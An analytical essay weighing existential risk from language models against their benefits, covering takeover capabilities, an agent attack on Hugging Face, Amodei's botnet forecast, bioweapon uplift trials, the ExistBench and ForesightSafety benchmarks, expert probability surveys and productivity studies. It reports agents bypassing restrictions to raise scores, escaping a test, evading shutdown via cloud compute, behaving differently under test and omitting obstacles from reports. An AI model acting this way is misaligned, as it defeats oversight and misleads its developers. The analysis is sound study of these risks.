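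Franzen, the journalist who described the Hugging Face attack, suggests in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. This is mostly hope, since being good at reaching a goal doesn't determine what the goal is. The July attack is also slight evidence against it, because OpenAI found that an unreleased research model, more capable than the public one, did most of the damage. Franzen worries more about people using AI against each other, which is reasonable.

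### Persuasion, science and money

Baum thought LLMs already showed real promise at social manipulation, and more evidence of the same kind has appeared since. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that in experiments AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. These experiments usually measure changes of opinion. RAND's plans needed people who would keep helping for months, perhaps against their own interests, which is much harder to achieve than a change of opinion.

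Language models have become far better at research since Galactica, which made up science, at least where a computer can check the answer. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that week that both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Earlier that month, a start-up's research system running an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a long-standing conjecture about quantum computers on the third day of a run.

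An example from biology is less clear-cut. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a well-known gene-editing tool. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was essentially the same as an unpublished finding that the team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied. The amount of human guidance matters because Baum asked whether a model could lead the development of a technology by itself. A takeover would also require someone or something to build that technology.

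On economic productivity, Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly program four years ago and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. This easily meets the weaker version of Baum's requirement, which is that AI can earn money. It is weaker evidence for the stronger version, an economy that no longer needs people, because software is unusually easy to automate when the work, tools and tests are already on a computer.

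| Characteristic, with the 2024 judgment | Best evidence in late 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification: gains within single fields, far short | Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research; Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts | Research with no human supervision; control over chips |
| Strategizing: poor, the most important gap | Hundreds of agents divided up and coordinated an attack | Long, secret plans that survive determined opponents |
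| Social manipulation: substantial promise | AI-written content influences people about as well as human writing | Lasting help from people who would object if they understood |
| Hacking: a tool in people's hands, far short | Thousands of unknown flaws found; agents broke out of a test and into a company | Holding on to hijacked systems once defenders respond |
| Technology research: helpful but unreliable, far short | Proofs of famous open problems; a claimed enzyme discovery | Designing and building powerful physical technology alone |
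| Economic productivity: substantial promise, doubtful business | Models write most of the code at major AI companies | Running the physical economy without people |
| Dangerous goals: evidence pointing both ways | Agents bypassed restrictions to finish tasks or raise scores | A lasting aim of a model's own, incompatible with human control |

Models have advanced furthest in hacking and are advancing fastest in intelligence amplification. Both raise P_T, the probability in Baum's formula that a system could take over. Strategizing deserves the most attention now, because many of the entries in the last column depend on it. A model that planned well for months against people trying to stop it would have a better chance of keeping stolen computers, recruiting helpers and hiding its actions.

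### Could agents take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that treats the Hugging Face attack as a warning. Franzen quotes his fear that agents like these might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within six to 12 months. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. Amodei thought such a botnet might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that later systems would do more if they became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

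Amodei, who had proposed aviation-style safety rules in June, now asked the whole industry to slow down. As a first step, Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of permanent access its employees have, but it did not pause its own training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that the pace needed managing and promised similar access.

Security specialists quoted in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) were much less impressed. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies that taking over all of it would be nearly impossible and very expensive. She wanted to know what "take over" meant in practice. Greg Notch of Expel complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the idea could become reality.

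Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said that an ordinary botnet runs on its victims' machines for almost nothing, whereas a swarm of agents needs a model and a great deal of computing power. If the attackers use a commercial model, its owner can notice and cut them off. If they download one, they still have to pay for the computers. John Thickstun of Cornell University similarly told Ortutay that few places in the world could run the most capable models, because they need huge data centres.

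Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, doubts that this restraint is so strong. He told Ortutay that a system could arrange to run on a cloud provider's computers, either by paying for them or by hiding from whoever pays, and that its developer could then no longer switch it off. The system could go on to hack more hardware or find money.

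The hijacked computers in a botnet don't each need to run a language model. They could run ordinary malicious software while a few agents elsewhere direct them. That would take far less computing power, but it would bring back a weak point, because defenders who found those few agents could leave the network without direction. So the computing requirement seems to be a serious obstacle to a permanent takeover but a smaller one to a very damaging attack.

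An attack could do a lot of damage without reaching the whole internet. In 2024 a faulty update from a single security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect, and that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage.

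The sceptics have the better case against the literal forecast. Amodei gave few details of how the takeover would work, and the swarm he based the forecast on had fewer safeguards than a released model. The forecast covers March to September 2027, so it has not yet failed or come true. Even if he is right, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would be a disaster well short of an existential catastrophe, unless the attack also gave AI systems power over the world that people could never take back.

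### Measuring help with biological weapons

The scoring so far covers what models could do on their own. When a person misuses a model, it only has to supply what that person lacks. According to ABC News, RAND's researchers also considered misuse, in a pathogen scenario where people, not an autonomous AI, oversee and carry out the attack.

The relevant measure is uplift, or how much better a person does at a dangerous task with a model than without it. Exam scores are a poor substitute, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use to someone who lacks laboratory skills or could have found the same answers online. Researchers therefore measure uplift with randomized trials, like those used in medicine. They randomly assign untrained people to two groups and give both the same harmless tasks, which require skills similar to those needed for the dangerous ones.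 Both groups may use the internet, but only one may also use language models. Any difference between their results that is too large to be explained by chance is the uplift.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues (2026), reports a trial of this kind with 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The main measure was how many completed the core series of tasks. About four people (5.2 per cent) did so in the group with models and five (6.6 per cent) in the group with only the internet, so the trial found no significant uplift. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean models hindered people, to 2.6 times.

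This is the right sort of experiment, and its result is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show much more than that. Only nine people finished in total, so the experiment could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. A determined group might have more time than the volunteers, some relevant training and more practice at getting good answers from a model. Most importantly, the models are now more than a year old, and laboratory trials take so long that their results will always be out of date in this way.

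Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models could meaningfully help novices make such weapons. This is a much weaker finding than showing that the models can help, but it is a defensible basis for precautions when the harm could be so large.

Some requests are hard for the safeguards to handle. ABC News describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which Claude refused to help with a research proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic accepted that such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments but could also make the virus more dangerous. An uplift trial can indicate how much an answer to such a request would help, but not whether the model should give it.

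### Two benchmarks for existential threat

Trials are slow and expensive, so a benchmark that measured existential danger directly would be very convenient. Two groups have tried to make one.

*Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ExistBench, which contains 2,138 short passages, half in English and half in Chinese, about humans and AI assistants in conflict. Their six themes include revenge, seizing power and escaping control. The researchers wrote 70 passages themselves, had a language model write more in the role of a novelist, and filtered the results by hand.

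The test presents each of these passages as the beginning of the model's own reply, not as a question. Each passage ends with a phrase such as "My actions are as follows:", and the model continues from there. Another language model, guided by examples that people have marked, then gives the continuation two scores from 0 to 1. The resistance rate measures how hostile the continuation is towards humans. The threat rate measures how far it contains specific and feasible ways to harm them that an AI assistant could carry out "now or in the future".

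Cui and colleagues tested ten models, mostly from the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao families. Even when instructed to be a loyal assistant, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66 per cent for resistance and 40 per cent for threat on the English passages. On an older set of harmful requests, it scored 8 and 6 per cent.

The design nearly guarantees these alarming numbers. If the text so far is the speech of a machine that hates people, the most fitting continuation is more of the same. Baum made the underlying point in 2024, arguing that when models write about acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, this shows that they can produce such text, not that they have such aims.

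They show even less about ability. Writing about launching a nuclear strike doesn't give a model access to missiles. The judging model can assess whether a plan sounds feasible, but it can't test the plan. The phrase "now or in the future" also lets the score include powers that no model has yet.

A second part of ExistBench is more informative. It offered models equal numbers of tools for protecting and for destroying humanity, and the models often chose the destructive ones. An agent acts on what it writes, so a hostile passage inserted into its text might indeed lead to a hostile act. That is a good reason to keep strangers from writing the start of an agent's replies. However, the tools in this test are only names, descriptions and settings. The test shows which tools a model would choose if it had them, but the difficulty in causing a real catastrophe lies in getting a tool that could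 do it.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of risks, 94 in all, from privacy and hate speech to loss of control, self-replication and power-seeking. It tested 22 models, first with plain prompts and then with five methods of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Claude models scored safest overall, followed closely by the DeepSeek and GPT families. Nearly all models did worse on catastrophic risks and on acting as agents than on familiar subjects such as harmful content.

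That last finding is useful to developers, and it is plausible because they have had years to train models on the familiar subjects. Tong and colleagues also report that power-seeking did not grow in simple proportion to the autonomy they gave a model, so a test of a chatbot may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves as an agent. But the benchmark mostly compares how well models behave when somebody tempts them, so a weak model that behaves badly would rank last even though it threatens nobody. The safest model in the ranking can still be the most able to do damage. The Claude family, which tops this table, also includes the model that found thousands of unknown flaws in the world's software.

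### What the developers conclude

Developers publish a system card for most major models, describing each model's abilities and safety tests. Some also publish separate reports on the largest risks. The three leading companies ask somewhat different questions, so their conclusions are only partly comparable.

Anthropic estimates danger most directly. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI rates models by ability. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one rated "Critical" could open entirely new ones. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and then GPT-5, as High in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that they could help a novice do severe harm. Google DeepMind also sets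 levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection, and in November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of them.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its safety chief, the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI reported that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of those tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Shelving a finished model is expensive, so the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that the tests affect what OpenAI releases. It is also evidence that a leading company can finish training a model before discovering that it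 is unfit to release.

These companies test their own models and profit when the models pass, but they also know far more about them than anyone else does. Bengio and colleagues, who don't sell models, add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Their report says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in poor rules and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

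None of these documents describes a current model as able to cause an existential catastrophe. But one reader may take "very low" to mean one chance in a thousand, and another may take it to mean one in ten million. With eight billion lives at stake, the expected loss is eight million deaths in the first case and 800 in the second.

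## Putting a probability on catastrophe

Nearly every published probability of an AI catastrophe refers to systems that nobody has built yet. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but AI has never caused an extinction. The numbers are therefore judgements that depend heavily on who makes them and how the question is asked.

### What AI researchers answered

The most quoted figures come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to more than 18,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on the subject. About 15 per cent (2,778 people) replied, and each saw only some of the questions.

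In answer to one question, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Kauk (2026) re-examined the same data in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

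One high answer can raise the mean far above the median. If five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 per cent, the median (the middle answer) is 5 per cent and the mean is 16.2 per cent. A government that forbids any project with more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would allow this one if it used the median and forbid it if it used the mean. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 400 million using the median and about 1.3 billion using the mean.

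The mean is the right figure for an expected loss if each of the five is equally likely to be right. The median would stay at 5 per cent even if the highest estimate rose from 60 to 99. But the mean can depend heavily on a single careless answer. If the pessimist had said 20 per cent, the mean would have been 8.2 per cent and the project would have gone ahead. Anyone who uses the mean should therefore check how much of it comes from a few people.

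The researchers' answers don't seem to have been very stable. Grace and colleagues asked another 661 people a narrower question, about a catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet the estimates were higher, with a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19.4 per cent. Grace and colleagues also mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. People gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other rare events.

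AI researchers are not trained forecasters either. In the same survey, they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, but the AI-written proofs of November 2026 came after three years. The researchers therefore estimated the risk of extinction while expecting slower progress. This doesn't show that their estimates were too low, since faster progress could also bring better safeguards.

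Individual experts disagree even more than the averages suggest. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. The survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. Thinking about the danger may reveal how serious it is, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it.

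Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to a Harvard audience that had come to hear about the subject. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. They had chosen to attend, and they had seen two more years of progress than the researchers of 2023, so we can infer little from their answers about what the public thinks.

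### When forecasters argued

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tested whether argument would bring people's forecasts closer together. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts, explained them, tried to persuade one another and revised their numbers. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future.

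In the forecasting tournament reported by Karger and colleagues (2023) in *Forecasting existential risks*, the median domain expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. The two groups' beliefs hardly converged over the tournament.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. This time the question covered existential catastrophe more broadly, including a collapse in population or well-being. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The two sides had plenty of time to exchange facts, so they probably disagreed about something more basic, such as how readily to believe in an unprecedented event.

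The tournament also asked short-range questions, which can be used to check who forecasts well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four results, three on tests of knowledge and reasoning and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. For AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent.

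That favours the experts, but it doesn't settle the argument about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects like renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate, and their accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. Predicting how fast AI will improve is also a different task from predicting whether people will lose control of it.

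Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts do, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in a spring 2026 panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

### The warnings from inside Anthropic

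On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

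Hubinger was talking about future AI systems, not Claude as it is now. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he considers the risk from current models low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems help build more powerful successors. Anthropic's August safety report also found a low risk that its models would do AI research on their own with catastrophic results, but Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, notes that the company was less confident of this than before.

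Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares Hubinger's figure with the 10 per cent median from AI researchers in an earlier round of the Grace survey. Hubinger's figure is far more alarming, even though the numbers are similar. It covers only the death of everyone within ten years, whereas the researchers' question set no deadline and included permanent disempowerment.

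Critics suspect hype, since Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. This explanation fits Coxon badly because, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He does still have a stake in OpenAI. A smear also seems unlikely, since he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

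But sincerity doesn't make a forecast accurate. People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in alignment, much as they were more likely to attend the Harvard event. Hubinger has seen unreleased models and knows how well the safety methods work, which is a good reason to take him seriously about both. Whether a superintelligence could kill everyone also depends on biology, industry and war, where he has no special advantage. He gave no calculation for his "more than 10 per cent", so an outsider can't tell which of these questions influenced it most.

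The July break-in at Hugging Face helped prompt Coxon to speak out. Hall (2026) interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dinaburg largely agrees with those who blame poor security for the incidents so far, but he conceded that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

### Why 241 language models agree on 10 per cent

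In November 2026 Kauk put the main question from the Grace survey, word for word, to 241 LLMs from 33 developers. He asked each model for a probability, a 90 per cent confidence range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. He ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from none to the maximum. This took 3,330 requests and cost about 35 dollars.

The models' median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Human researchers' answers varied five times as much. Loss of control was the cause in 88 per cent of the models' answers. Extra reasoning barely changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the ranges.

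The 241 answers probably agree because the models learned from much of the same text, which likely included the question, the published survey results and years of articles repeating them. Kauk found that 18 per cent of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also train models to give measured answers on controversial subjects, which could narrow the spread further. Statistically, 241 independent judgements would fix the average to within about a third of a percentage point, but these answers are probably too closely related to be that precise.

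One result that fits less neatly is that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Kauk raises the possibility that better models have some insight into what AI can do. They may also just have absorbed more writing by people worried about AI. He suggests training a model without the published estimates and seeing whether its answer changes. That would be a much better test than asking more models.

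### Building a probability from steps

A risk model offers an alternative to asking for one big number. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to break a scenario into steps, estimate each one and combine the results. Their basic formula is:

risk = how often somebody starts the sequence × the probability that it succeeds × the harm if it does

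The process has six stages. Researchers first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They then split each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate. Next, they estimate the risk without AI, using past cases where they can. Fourth, they pick evidence about what a model can do, usually benchmark scores. They then ask experts how that ability would change each part. Finally, they combine the parts into an estimate of the total risk.

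Suppose 20 criminal groups each try twice a year to sabotage a water company. To succeed, they must enter its network (20 per cent), reach the controls (10 per cent) and avoid detection for long enough to do damage (50 per cent). Each percentage assumes that the previous step has worked. Each attempt has a 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01 chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks from 40 attempts is 0.4 a year. If each successful attack causes 50 million dollars of damage, the expected damage is 20 million dollars a year.

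With a language model, thirty groups each try four times a year, and their chances at the first two steps rise to 30 and 20 per cent. That makes 120 attempts, each with a 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03 chance of success, so 3.6 attacks are expected to succeed. Expected damage is 180 million dollars, nine times as much as before, because the number of attempts and the success rate have both tripled. A lock that halves the chance of reaching the controls would also halve the expected damage. All these numbers are invented to show how each factor affects the total.

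Murray and colleagues connect the steps with real models by asking experts questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop certain malware if its LLM could solve a given coding task but none harder. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. In one check, the researchers secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. This is an encouraging sign that experts notice bad numbers in a field they know, though the test was small.

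Extinction is much harder to estimate than cybercrime because experts have no past rate of loss of control to start from. Murray and colleagues also do not claim that their method suits diffuse harms that build up over time, which seems to exclude much of Baum's gradual takeover. Splitting one route into ten doubtful steps can make almost anything look impossible, and leaving out other routes to the same end also makes the total too low. The method is most useful for showing which step people disagree about.

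### Guesswork, vague scenarios and calm markets

Axios called the Anthropic warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". It is fair to call a 10 per cent chance of extinction a guess, because nobody can check it against a record of similar decades. But a company that releases a model has already judged the danger small enough, whether or not it writes down a figure. Writing one down lets other people challenge it, and a prediction of ten times more damage is easier to prove wrong than one of "significantly" more. The guesswork is a good reason to doubt that the figure is precise, but a poor reason to treat the probability as zero.

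Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that the warnings don't specify what would happen. He defines risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, meaning the chance of a dangerous event, the value of what it threatens, and how easily that could be destroyed. He considers "AI" too vague to be a hazard. If the fear is that someone will use AI to design a virus, then the virus is the direct hazard, and epidemiologists know more about it than AI researchers do. If people could eventually design the virus without AI, then AI only makes it arrive sooner, and the world needs better public health either way.

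Benthall is right about the surveys. One researcher might answer 5 per cent because of engineered plagues and another because of permanent rule by machines, and a government can't learn from the average which to prepare for. A risk model can avoid this problem by specifying the virus, the people who would make it and the defences in their way. Benthall's point about dates is weaker. Ten more years might be enough to build those defences, and a technology that makes several hazards more likely is worth controlling even if each hazard also needs its own experts.

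A third objection comes from economics. If people expected the world to end soon, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow and spend, so interest rates would have to rise to persuade anyone to lend. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that rates did not reflect such an expectation. It would also seem foolish for investors to pay trillions of dollars for AI companies if they thought extinction was likely.

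How much calm markets prove depends on the size of the danger. A 10 per cent chance of extinction over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, so a saver who might not live to collect would want roughly one extra percentage point of interest. Rates move that much for many other reasons. A 5 per cent chance spread over a century would add only about a twentieth of a point. But a 50 per cent chance within five years is about 13 per cent a year, and its effect on rates would be very hard to miss. Calm markets are decent evidence that investors don't expect extinction soon, but they can't be used to choose between Hubinger's estimate and a much lower one.

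Share prices are even weaker evidence of the risk. A share that would make its owner rich in nine futures out of ten can still be a good purchase if everyone dies in the tenth, because its value would then matter to no one. A trader who correctly predicts extinction also cannot collect the winnings, and investors may misjudge the odds.

### How to carry a range through an assessment

These estimates differ in what they count and how long they allow, so an assessor should line up both before comparing them.

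| Who | Event caused by future AI | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 655 other AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | The same | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Domain experts and superforecasters (Karger and colleagues) | Extinction | 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |
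| Evan Hubinger | Death of all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| 241 LLMs (Kauk) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median 10% |

All the estimates in this table are for future models, not current ones. Hubinger's 10 per cent, for example, doesn't apply to the model a doctor uses to draft referral letters, because Hubinger calls the risk from such models low. Current models need their own, much lower range.

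Averaging the table into one number would also be a mistake, because the rows describe different events and the last one probably repeats the others. It is better to carry a low, a middle and a high estimate through every later calculation, including any that converts deaths into money.

A risk model has to carry the range of estimates for each step through to the final result. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and the assessor thinks the chance of each is either 10 or 50 per cent but has no idea which. If all three chances are low, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent. If all three are high, it is 12.5 per cent. If the three doubts are unrelated, all eight combinations of low and high are equally likely, and the mean chance of catastrophe across them is 2.7 per cent.

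Real estimates have more than two possible values, so assessors use a computer to combine them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts by fitting a curve called a Beta distribution to the experts' estimates of each probability. The computer then draws a value from each curve, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. The assessor can see the range of results and how often they exceed any given level.

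The doubts about the three steps may be related, though, as Baum's six capabilities are, because all three steps might depend on whether models can plan well against determined opponents. In that case the chances are either all low or all high, and the mean is (0.1 + 12.5) ÷ 2 = 6.3 per cent, more than twice as high as before. A simulation that treats the steps as independent would then make the assessor both too optimistic and too confident.

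With eight billion lives at stake, the low, mean and high figures give expected losses of 8 million, 504 million and one billion deaths. The assessor can ask whether the decision changes anywhere in that range. If the rule is to accept no more than one chance in 10,000, the project fails even on the low estimate, so the assessor needn't settle which estimate is right. If the limit is 5 per cent, the answer depends on whether the three doubts are related, so that is what to investigate next.

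## Counting the benefits and the everyday harms

Judging whether LLMs are worth their dangers means comparing the expected loss from a catastrophe with the benefits that remain after subtracting the harm the models already do. Researchers measure the benefits in four main ways: hours saved, performance in controlled trials, company profits, and the payment users would want for giving up the tools. The results range from almost nothing to nearly $200 billion a year, partly because each measure leaves out something that another includes.

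### Hours saved

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists put most of that time back into research. Many of the researchers who ran the survey work at Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

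Most people save much less. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,000 American workers that summer for *AI and Time at Work*. A third said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9 per cent said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for more than half of the hours saved, so an average would describe very few workers. In households earning at least $100,000, 54 per cent of workers saved an hour or more, compared with 19 per cent in households earning under $50,000.

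All these figures rely on people judging their own time, which they do badly. METR (2026) found that in early 2025 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

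METR thinks the new figures are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Their reluctance is decent evidence that programmers value the tools, but it doesn't show how much time the tools save.

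Even when chatbots save time, workers may not earn more. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to payroll records. They found that chatbots saved about 2.8 per cent of working hours but had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation (summarised in Sumi, 2026, *The real ROI of AI for knowledge work*).

### Performance in controlled trials

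A randomised trial avoids the problem of self-report by measuring what people produce. The best recent one, *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026), randomly gave 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools either a ChatGPT Pro account or a computer without internet access. The apprentices first did a baseline task alone, then attempted one task from their curriculum and two deliberately beyond it.

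AI raised the apprentices' scores by between 26 and 44 percentage points, roughly doubling them. On the two tasks beyond their training, the gain was between 26 and 31 points. After each task, the apprentices answered four questions about it without AI, and those who had used AI understood the material at least as well as those who had not. Measures of time saved leave out this kind of benefit because they don't count work that people could not have done before.

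The main weakness of the German study is that the apprentices without AI also had no internet, because their official exams don't allow it. A programmer at work who lost access to LLMs could still search the web, so the result probably overstates the gain in an ordinary office. The 2025 biology trial was a fairer test of what a model adds because both groups had the internet.

Measuring only how fast people work can also miss a decline in quality. Klier (2026), in *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, reports an experiment with 128 employees of a multinational industrial company. AI made them faster at every task. It also improved the quality of their work when they packaged or created knowledge, but made it worse when they acquired knowledge.

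### Profits and the value to users

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey. Eighty per cent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. About 6 per cent reported a large effect on profit.

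Some of the missing profit may never have existed, since people overestimate their own gains. Companies may also not have worked out where to use AI. *Mapping AI into Production* describes a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The start-ups that received it found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. The largest revenue gains were among the most successful firms, so a typical start-up should expect a smaller increase.

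But profit is a poor measure of benefit. If every law firm in a town learns to draft contracts in half the time, and competition forces them to halve their fees, their profits may not change even though their clients are much better off.

Economists call users' gain from a product consumer surplus, the difference between what it is worth to them and what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share of people who refused each amount to draw a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user.

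In March 2026 that average was $124.50 a month. With about 115 million adult users, the annual total was:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = about $172 billion

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the value of generative AI at $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

The median value in March was only about $11 a month. Using it instead of the mean would give a total of about $16 billion. The mean is the right figure for a total, but much of it comes from a minority of users. About 12 per cent refused even $500. The researchers capped their value at $500, which may make the estimate too low. However, the offer was hypothetical, which made it easier to refuse.

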